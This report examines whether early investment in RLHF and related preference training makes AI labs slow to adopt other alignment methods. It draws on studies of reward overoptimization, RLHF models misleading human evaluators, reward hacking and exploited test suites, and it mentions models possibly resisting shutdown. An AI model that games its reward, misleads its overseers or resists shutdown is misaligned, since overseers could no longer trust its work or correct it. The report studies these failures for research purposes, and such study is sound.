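# Does early investment in preference-feedback training make AI labs slow to adopt other alignment methods?

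## Preference-feedback training and the claim that labs are slow to leave it

Preference-feedback training uses judgments, made by people or other AI models, of which of two or more outputs is better to train an AI model. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn its language model GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. The companies that build the largest models, usually called AI labs, have since built software, labelling contracts and teams around the method. They use it both to make products pleasant to use and for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If the method stops working for alignment on more capable systems, will labs be slow to replace it because of what they have invested in it?

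Preference-feedback training is older than chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, such as the points in a video game, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead had a person compare pairs of short stretches of the program's behaviour, then fitted a reward to those choices. Paul Christiano took up the work with the alignment of stronger future systems in mind, but the technique also suited language models, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful one.

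### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, a stage called pretraining. It is then good at continuing a passage but unreliable at answering questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the steps that became the standard way to make models answer more reliably.

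The researchers first had about 40 contractors write demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the model wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked the answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the judgments. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the probability that a judge prefers A is

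P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a judge picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these predictions, since the formula uses only the gap. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss here is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

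The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group with about 70% accuracy. The reward score used in the rest of the process is therefore a rough summary of what a particular group of people tended to like.

The last step is reinforcement learning against that number. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, this can carry the model toward strange answers unlike any that the judges compared, where the scores mean little. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

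objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each answer's probability. An answer that training has made ten times more likely incurs a penalty of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. If β is 0.1, for example, the answer needs about 0.23 more reward to offset that penalty.

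The contractors preferred the finished model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Results like these explain why other labs copied the method.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a later shortcut that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who has trained several open models with DPO, says in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that it gets about 80% or more of the final performance at a far lower cost. DPO still depends on judgments of which output is better, so a lab that moves to it from RLHF changes its algorithm but still relies on the same source of guidance.

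### What a lab acquires in order to run it

Computing time was a small part of the bill in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues' largest reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That is under 2%. The rest of what a lab takes on is harder to price:

- Labelling contracts. Labs buy most comparisons from outside vendors. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of the same course, from 2026, puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the accompanying textbook, classes that as one of the smaller contracts and describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks. He thinks it likely that labs have spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model.
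- Guidelines. Buyer and vendor agree on long documents that tell labellers how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness or harm. These rarely leave the lab. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, according to Lambert, who recovered a copy.
- Reward-model and reinforcement-learning code. A PPO run needs four models at once, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out: the model in training, a frozen copy for the drift penalty, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well an answer is going.
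- Evaluations. The team has to find out within weeks whether new labels improve the model, so that the vendor can correct course before the contract ends. Lambert warns that teams without working evaluations end up collecting data from models they do not trust.
- Specialist staff. Twenty people signed the InstructGPT paper. Part of what such a team owns is knowledge of what goes wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found, for instance, that training a reward model as large as GPT-3 could be unstable, and they used one of 6 billion parameters instead.

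Lambert's figures are one practitioner's account. He bought this kind of data while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and he notes that larger contracts vary widely. The figures still give the order of magnitude, and spending half a million dollars gives a company that spends billions on computing hardware little reason to stay with a method.

Preference comparisons also become less useful as models change. They work best when the compared answers come from the model in training or a close relative, so a new family of models needs new comparisons. A stockpile of old labels is therefore a weak reason to stay with the method. The code, vendor relationships and staff stay useful longer. Vendors schedule their labellers weeks or months ahead, so a lab that has already placed many orders cannot immediately move that labour to other work.

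### What it means for the method to fail at scale

Preference-feedback training depends on someone being able to say which answer is better. That is a fair assumption for two summaries of a short article, but much less safe for two long computer programs that the judge could not have written. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests this on question-answering and programming tasks. After RLHF, human evaluators approved the outputs more often, although the outputs were no better at the task, and they passed a substantially larger share of wrong ones. In the question-answering task, more evaluators marked incorrect arguments as correct with complete confidence.

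The same researchers also trained models on a more faithful reward, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Better judging might therefore repair the method. Scalable oversight tries to provide it through techniques, such as debate between models, that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. But the researchers could count the errors because someone could tell right answers from wrong ones. Where nobody can, the approval rate goes up and no one can check it against accuracy.

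The other part of failing at scale concerns how strongly training optimizes a language model against its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both reward models. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

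They fitted a curve to the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far optimization has gone. For the simplest method, which draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score is

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has no connection with the penalty weight above). The peak lies at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, purely as an example, the best point is d = 2, where the gain is 1, and by d = 4 the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is R(d) = d × (α − β log d), which also turns over. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, separates this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model really does get better at earning the reward, on new prompts too. The reward has simply come apart from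 what people wanted.

It is not clear how much of this gets worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues compared only two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both tiny by present standards. The larger one gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The setup also leaves out the failure described first, because the gold model is correct by definition and no answer can fool it. In their runs, raising the drift penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the peak gold score, though they caution that this result may depend on the settings.

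A lab could respond by buying more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled how much this would help. In their model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so training can do no better than find the best of those, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of log N. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 10%. Their experiments, again with a large reward model in place of people, fitted the law closely. More labels therefore help only slowly, and a lab that responds to failure by buying more of them should not expect much improvement.

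### The lock-in claim and a test for it

The lock-in claim is that labs, because they invested early and heavily in preference-feedback training, will keep using it even after it has failed on more capable systems and a better method is available. No one author seems to defend the whole claim, but different people have argued for parts of it. It draws on some ideas from economics. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on early events, including small ones, such as which technique a lab happened to try first. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no present choice can recover, such as last year's labelling contract. A switching cost is the future money, effort and lost output needed to change methods. It could include new code, new evaluations and perhaps a weaker model during the change.

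A sensible lab ignores sunk costs and counts switching costs. Let G be what it gains if the new method works, L what it loses if the method does not work, C the switching cost, and q the probability that it works. The lab should switch when

qG − (1 − q)L > C

Suppose a lab gains G if a new method works, loses L if it fails, and spends C on switching either way. Switching is worthwhile when the probability of success, q, exceeds (L + C)/(G + L), which doesn't depend on past spending. If G = 10, L = 5 and C = 4, all in the same unit, the break-even point is q = 0.6. A lab that gives the new method a 50% chance is right to wait, and past investment isn't needed to explain the delay. If a lab gives it an 80% chance and still waits, something else must explain the delay, possibly lock-in.

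So for the claim to be true of a particular lab, three things must hold:

1. Preference-feedback training failed, in one of the two senses above, on something the lab cared about.
2. A better method was available to the lab at the time.
3. The lab's delay was longer than switching costs and reasonable doubt about the new method explain.

A lab is slow to leave preference-feedback training only if a better method was available. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which takes its score from a check such as a test suite or a known answer, is an obvious candidate for mathematics and code. It offers much less for tone, tact or advice. Lambert describes preferences as what trainers use when there is no right answer. RLVR also has its own form of over-optimization, since models in training find ways to exploit the tests instead of solving the task. A lab that uses tests to train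 its models' coding and comparisons to train their manners may just be using each method where it works. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe systems that combine several such stages as increasingly common in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, so "leaving" preference feedback will often mean giving it a smaller share of the training.

Under the requirement of excess delay, a lab does not count as slow if it waits because switching would set it back a whole model generation, even if early investment is what made switching so difficult. The reason for the delay may not matter to someone worried about safety, because the failing method stays in use either way, but it affects which remedies would help. Money, shared tools or a proven alternative would help a lab that finds switching difficult more than one that cannot admit a mistake.

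"Lock-in" has two other meanings, both distinct from a lab's slowness to change alignment methods. Vendor lock-in happens when a customer builds a product on one supplier's system and would have to pay heavily to move. Labs can be locked in to labelling companies, which, Lambert says, often discount the first batches to get training teams hooked. But a lab can change either its labelling company or its method without changing the other. Value lock-in happens when particular values become fixed in AI systems, perhaps for a very long time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions. Any method that takes guidance from a small group would raise that worry, however quickly labs changed methods.

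Outsiders can rarely observe q or C, so excess delay is the hardest part of the test to check. One way around this is to compare when equally capable labs with access to the same published results adopted a new method. It would be evidence for lock-in if labs with large preference-training teams adopted it later than labs without them, and evidence against lock-in if they adopted it first.

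## The case that early investment slows the move to other methods

The parts of the lock-in argument come from people writing about different things: the limits of RLHF, how well safety techniques fit together, and why researchers pick the projects they do. Joined up, it has four premises:

1. Some limits of preference-feedback training are fundamental, so a lab cannot remove them with more labels or better code.
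2. The methods that might avoid those limits need different data, tools and skills.
3. A lab's existing tools, staff and public commitments tilt its choice towards the method it already has.
4. The lab therefore changes late, after switching would have paid.

The last step, from a tilt to a delay that switching costs do not explain, has the least evidence behind it.

### Limits that better feedback would not remove

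*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest list of RLHF's limits. It classes 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Better practice within RLHF could deal with the tractable problems. For example, some labellers rush because a vendor pays them by the example, and a lab can pay for more care. Only a different method would fully solve the fundamental problems, such as people's inability to judge difficult work. In one experiment the survey cites, people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two categories is soft and that better practice can ease even the fundamental problems.

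Some of these limits come from the form of the judgment, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. In their example, a judge always values type A answers at 1, but values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases and, overlooking their merit, at 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 on average by the judge's own marks, yet the judge picks A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula would then score B about 0.41 below A. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise but leave the order wrong. The lab could ask for scores instead, but people calibrate scores poorly and disagree about them more than about comparisons.

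The survey also contains the closest thing to an early warning about lock-in. Casper and colleagues wrote that relying on RLHF without other safety techniques "risks doubling-down on flawed approaches to AI alignment". They advised against using one method alone but did not predict how fast companies would adopt other methods. They proposed adding further layers of protection around RLHF.

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely accepts these limits but makes them look less specific to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical standpoint, treats reward hacking (scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted) as the result of making decisions with a wrong model of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the same failure across human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks, and calls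 it an inevitable consequence of optimizing under information bottlenecks. This idea, named the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, is still a hypothesis.

Skalse and colleagues proved a mathematical result in 2022 that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If the possible behaviours include some behaviour and every slight variation on it, two reward functions that each prefer some behaviours to others are unhackable only if they rank all behaviours in the same order. A safe stand-in for the real goal would therefore have to rank behaviours exactly as the goal does. With a finite list of behaviours, under a mild condition, a safe stand-in that differs from the goal always exists. Both results apply to any reward, including test suites, and neither shows how much damage hacking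 would do.

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific argument against RLHF, that no RLHF system can at once represent a diverse population, withstand attacks and changed conditions, and remain computationally feasible. In its analysis, the computation needed to achieve the first two goals together grows at least as fast as 2 to the power d, where d is the number of dimensions of context. At 50 dimensions, that factor is about a million billion. The paper's estimate that current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000 preference pairs is less convincing, because the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected in 2022 already contained nearly 200,000. The result also concerns fairness to a worldwide public, which is a different problem from a judge being unable to tell whether a long program works.

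Some limits of preference-feedback training may also apply to the method a lab adopts next. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that any fixed statement of human values will fail as systems grow more capable, because records of choices don't settle what people ought to choose, values conflict with no common scale, and AI systems change the world for which the values were written. He applies this to both RLHF and methods that infer goals from behaviour. Two of the ten fundamental problems in the 2023 survey also don't depend on who supplies the reward: a system can pursue the wrong goal in new conditions even after correct rewards, and reinforcement learning can favour seeking power. The premise about fundamental limits therefore stands, but several of the limits give a lab no reason to prefer another method.

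### What four alternatives could reuse

A lab that has used RLHF for years could move some of its contracts, code and staff to another method, though how much depends heavily on the method.

In **debate**, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. A lab that already trains on preference feedback can reuse its judges and reinforcement learning code. If the question is which of two answers is better, the verdict is a preference label, so debate becomes an aid to the existing method. Debate fits less well as the main training process. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that debate assumes a model acquires its abilities and its alignment together, whereas labs now instil most abilities in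 pretraining and only draw them out afterwards. A lab would have to reorder its training, and it would need judges who can follow an argument and guidelines for them.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from behaviour by finding a reward that would explain their demonstrations. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together towards goals that only the person knows, and the machine can ask questions. A lab's existing reinforcement learning code is still useful for these methods, since the inferred reward has to train a model. Labelling firms can supply demonstrations, as contractors did for InstructGPT, and old comparisons keep some value because researchers have proposed ways to combine them with demonstrations. But Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that demonstrations take more effort and expertise than comparisons, and that the demonstrator's skill limits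 their quality. This is a serious drawback for training systems that outperform their teachers. Assistance games also need settings in which a model works with a person over many steps, which a pipeline for rating single answers doesn't provide.

In training guided by model internals, researchers show a model examples of a concept such as honesty, record the activity inside the network, and look for a direction in that activity that goes with the concept. They can then strengthen or weaken that direction, or train the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful output. This needs little retraining, but it does need people who can interpret activations, which is a different specialism from reward modelling. It also still needs judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes steering a model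 away from reward hacking in coding tasks, using labels from an AI judge that the researchers had checked against a set of human labels. They had few examples, because detecting reward hacking took a lot of resources, and they studied one model in one main test environment. A preference-training team would be familiar with most of that work, apart from the steering.

A lab can also shape a model's values before post-training, through its pretraining data. Casper and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used a reward model to filter, weight or annotate pretraining text, and argued that this can work better than correcting the model later. A lab could therefore reuse its reward model and the guidelines behind it in this step, but not its reinforcement learning code. Experiments would be harder to run, because pretraining takes far more computation than RLHF did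 for InstructGPT. A team used to testing an idea after each batch of labels would have to try its ideas on small models and hope that they hold at full size. Its reward model, trained on chat answers, would also have to score ordinary web text.

| Alternative | What a lab could reuse | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Human judges, reinforcement learning code | Judges who can follow arguments, new guidelines, possibly a reordered training recipe |
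| Inferring goals from behaviour | Reinforcement learning code, contractors who write demonstrations | More expert demonstrators, tasks that a person and a model share over many steps |
| Training guided by model internals | AI judges, human-checked labels, evaluations | Specialists in reading activations, examples of the model's own bad behaviour |
| Shaping pretraining data | Reward model, guidelines | Pretraining-scale experiments, a reward model that works on ordinary text |

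None of the four would make everything a lab owns worthless. The premise about different assets applies best to proposals further from current practice. Dung and Mai give the example of Scientist AI, a plan by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. A lab would have to train its central parts from scratch. Dung and Mai consider RLHF, AI feedback and interventions on model internals largely compatible with one another and with today's training recipe, but say that fitting Scientist AI to that recipe would take substantial research.

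Dung and Mai's paper also gives a better reason to worry about easy alternatives. If ten safety techniques each fail a tenth of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that rate is one in ten. Techniques that share a lab's judges may well share the judges' mistakes, since someone fooled when comparing two programs may be fooled again when labelling one of them as honest. A lab that chose its next method by how little it had to change could end up with several techniques that fail in much the same cases. Dung and Mai don't accuse any lab of choosing this way. They recommend keeping some methods in reserve, such as a different way of training, in case models come to resist being shut down. A lab with no methods in reserve has the most difficulty switching when it most needs to.

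### How existing assets could tilt the choice

Under the break-even rule, a lab that would gain 10 if a switch succeeded and lose 5 if it failed, with a switching cost C of 4, should switch once its chance of success, q, exceeds 60%. Existing assets could interfere with this decision in three ways, each affecting a different part of the rule.

**Infrastructure** affects C. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, OpenAI's early internal tools, including a distributed reinforcement learning system called Rapid, let researchers run large experiments without rewriting code. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that ChatGPT inherited much of the code of WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to search the web. Researchers can test an idea that suits the existing system almost at once, but they must wait for engineers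 before testing one that doesn't. Similarly, some ideas in computing succeed because they suit the available chips (the "hardware lottery"). If this raises C from 4 to 6, the break-even point rises to 73%. A lab that gives the new method a 70% chance is then right to wait, so its delay is not lock-in.

**Hiring and promotion** can distort the lab's estimate of q, the chance that a rival method succeeds. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano recalls that some of his OpenAI colleagues began applying RLHF in production under Ryan Lowe, and that this effort became a separate team. Such a team hires for skill in the method, and its members presumably earn credit by improving it. If managers ask them about a rival, they may underrate it, honestly or not. Suppose the rival's true chance of success is 80% and the staff put it at 55%. The lab then keeps its method when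 it should switch, which is lock-in in the strict sense. A manager who personally chose the method may resist even more, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

The premise depends most on this channel, but the evidence for it is the thinnest, partly because labs do not publish who gets promoted for what. There is also some evidence against it, because specialists see the faults of their own tools. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the critics of RLHF include researchers at the labs that use it, and Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that research and product teams already knew many of its shortcomings. Christiano, who had done as much as anyone to start the method, left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory.

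A company that has publicly described RLHF as part of its safety strategy might also find it awkward to announce that the method no longer works. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* collects statements in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say that they use RLHF, and OpenAI's presents it as a way to make models safer and more aligned. But these statements describe a technique in use and don't commit the companies to keeping it. Dung and Mai report that by 2025 OpenAI listed defence in depth, the use of several protections at once, as a core principle, and Google DeepMind had set out an array of techniques. A company with that sort of strategy can add a method without admitting a mistake, and for the same reason the strategy doesn't require it to retire an old one.

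### Selection for work that shows results

A different mechanism could keep labs on the same path even if their staff had no attachment to past work. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes it in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when the usual evidence, such as a sensor reading, could be false. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate. He gets small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and his funders keep funding him. Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to the problems that matter most,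 but this is hard to measure, while Bob's results are easy to see. If this happens across a field, most people end up on tractable work, whether or not it is valuable.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 100 people start on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones have results to show, and the rest leave. After three years, 51 people remain on the easy problems and about one on the hard ones. This happens even though everyone judged their own results correctly and nobody had invested anything beforehand.

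In Wentworth's version for companies, Sam, the chief executive of a hypothetical lab, wants to win the race to build highly capable AI. He needs a safety strategy, either for appearances or because he is honestly concerned and good at rationalizing. He consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer holds that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's views, read loosely, could permit it. Sam adopts Paul's view as company policy, and an even more convenient version of it spreads through the lab. The names match those of OpenAI's chief executive and two well-known alignment thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano. Wentworth offers the story as an illustration and gives no evidence about any actual decision.

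Reviews posted later under the essay disagree about it. One reviewer marked it down and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. If nobody knows how to make progress on a problem, a year may well be better spent on a related problem that yields results. The reviewer also repeats the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor and a few people still do good work, so poor average work doesn't show that a field has failed. But the reviewer grants that the incentives at labs to think alignment is easy are "certainly real". A second reviewer found the account of people flinching from hard problems insightful, but doubted that a field should aim at one given problem, since good work can also come from curiosity and taste.

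Choosing tractable problems is good general advice, but it depends on progress carrying over to the hard ones. That is in doubt for tasks that judges cannot assess, where the approval rate can rise while accuracy doesn't. Yet Wentworth's own example is a poor criticism of preference feedback in particular, because Bob works on debate, one of its possible successors. Wentworth objects to most current alignment research, so a lab that left RLHF for debate would not have satisfied him.

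The selection model has a larger gap as support for lock-in, because its mechanism works just as well with no past investment. Alice and Bob are beginners with no equipment, contracts or reputation to protect, and Sam picks his strategy before his lab has built anything around it. The model can explain why labs persist with a method that shows results, but it gives no reason to think that labs with more invested would persist longer.

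The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If selection for visible results keeps labs using preference feedback, they will move quickly to any new method that shows visible results, however much they have spent on the old one. If lock-in keeps them there, the heaviest investors will still be slower to switch. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a useful test because its results are easy to see, and outsiders can work out some of the timing of its adoption from dated training recipes, such as those the Allen Institute for AI publishes.

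Early investment can still have an indirect effect by changing which problems are easy. Good labelling tools and a working reward model make a preference-feedback project more likely to produce results within the year, and selection then favours such projects more strongly. Increasing returns of this kind are a plausible way for early spending to delay change, though they work mainly through real switching costs.

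### Whether anyone at a lab makes the claim

Nobody who works or has worked at a leading lab appears to have publicly made the full lock-in claim. The phrase is easier to find outside the labs. AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers* reports the view of Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, that the industry has "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm". She is talking about the size of models and data centres, not preference feedback, and she links the choice to the dominance of cloud companies, which can bear the cost.

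Among people who worked inside the labs, Ngo comes closest to making this case. He recalls that around 2018 there were three plans for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors, one each from Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike. All three then worked on RLHF and justified it as a first step towards such plans. "To a first approximation, this next thing never came," Ngo writes. By his account, Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI models, which this report still counts as preference-feedback training.

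Christiano's 2023 defence is that people can hardly work productively on harder alignment problems before they have put basic solutions in place. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a basic solution can be the right place to start even if everyone then stays with it.

Ngo, however, attributes the staying to motivated reasoning rather than past investment. He says that people, himself included, wanted to do influential work, that such work came with money, prestige and closeness to power, and that researchers were reluctant to criticise powerful colleagues. A new lab with no reward-model code or labelling contracts would offer its staff the same temptations. He also expects labs to push hard on better oversight, because it would let them train models on tasks that nobody can currently check, though he thinks they will stop at a version too weak for much more capable systems. He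 therefore expects labs to adopt whatever is commercially rewarding, which fits poorly with the idea that they cannot change methods. His essay is one participant's recollection, with many of the motives inferred from outside, and it gives no date by which a better method was ready and a lab passed it over.

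## The case that the investment carries over to better methods

In a 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research, Paul Christiano argued that RLHF lays the groundwork for the methods that should follow it. If he is right, a lab that has spent years on preference feedback can switch methods more easily than one starting from nothing. Several readers disputed parts of his argument in the comments.

### Why Christiano wanted RLHF first

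Christiano says he has thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it towards actions that people rate highly. People, perhaps with AI help, would rate each action by how much they expect to like its consequences. He expected simple versions to run into trouble and possibly fail altogether, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But many of the proposed fixes also involve learning from expensive judgments. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF to make work on those difficulties possible and to motivate it.

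His reasons for putting basic solutions first are partly practical. Few people will believe a warning that RLHF would fail in some subtle way if nobody has built it or watched it fail. Once it exists, researchers can check their predictions about it. They can also find out which older worries matter, since in his view much of the earlier alignment work addressed problems that RLHF solves and neglected the ones it doesn't.

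He also argues that RLHF shares parts with debate and recursive reward modelling, which he considers plausible ways to align systems slightly more capable than people. In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on tasks they can judge, use those assistants to help them judge harder tasks, and train the next assistants on the results. All three methods learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. In the earlier break-even example, if shared parts cut the switching cost from 4 to 2, the threshold falls from 60% to 47%. Proposals that don't learn from judgments at all, such as Scientist AI, get little of this saving.

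Christiano expects engineering experience to help even with very different proposals. He says that some of the alignment plans Eliezer Yudkowsky often dismisses as too complicated to work in practice are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. In his experience, people can build complex things in small steps, and most practical difficulties shrink with testing. This part of the argument is hard to check because nobody has built one of the very different proposals at a leading lab's scale.

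Critics of RLHF research say that it hides problems, because people have no reason to look deeper when a model seems well behaved. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He adds that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseers. The 2024 experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators supports this. Christiano also doubts that leaving superficial faults in place would push companies towards deep fixes, since they could use cruder patches or add RLHF later.

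He wants each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he rejects any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. His examples include getting correct answers where overseers cannot easily judge, and fixing cases where a model seems to know something it isn't telling. Spending a labelling budget on a friendlier tone would not meet that standard, so his argument covers only part of what labs have invested.

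### Whether RLHF made the products

In the longest dispute in the comments on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and said he had warned people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

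Christiano thought that supervised training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. OpenAI had released one version of its model tuned on examples and a later one trained with RLHF, and he considered the difference between them real but modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, its easy access and the public's surprise at how good the underlying models already were. He also thought that somebody would eventually have done RLHF anyway.

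Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion 2–5% of it, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are guesses, and they are about the effect of the product more than the effect of the training method.

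Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its failure would suggest that the alternatives were not good enough to sell. One reply blamed poor training instead, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models tuned on examples did not. Without the details of Microsoft's training, we can't tell from Sydney whether the alternatives were good enough.

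The dispute matters here because commercial return gives labs a reason to keep investing that is unrelated to safety. If Habryka is right, labs would fund preference feedback even if it led to no better alignment method, and a team proposing debate would compete for staff with work that brings in customers. If Christiano is right, that incentive was weak in 2022, though he too expected RLHF to matter more to revenue over time. Companies may have good reason to keep using a profitable method in their products, and doing so slows alignment work only if it takes people or computing time that the next method needs.

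### What followed the plan for 2018

When Christiano made this argument in 2017, he intended to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and to build an initial prototype of iterated amplification on them around the end of that year. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it more useful in the next round.

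In October 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and replaced the person with a hand-written program. They did not test it on language models. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The researchers stated that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments used no labellers and no reward model, so they reused nothing from RLHF.

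Christiano later judged both of his dates about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from 2017, that correction moves his date for the amplification prototype from the end of 2018 to 2021. A closely related system appeared in September 2021.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had GPT-3 summarise passages of a novel, then summarise those summaries, until one short text covered the whole book. Labellers compared two summaries of the same input at each stage, so they never had to read the book. Having them read it would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive. The training steps were much the same as those OpenAI used for InstructGPT a few months later.

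People who had read the books rated over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, but on average the summaries were well below human ones. Further training on the higher stages disappointed the researchers, and their last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Errors from the lower stages built up, and others came from splitting the books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

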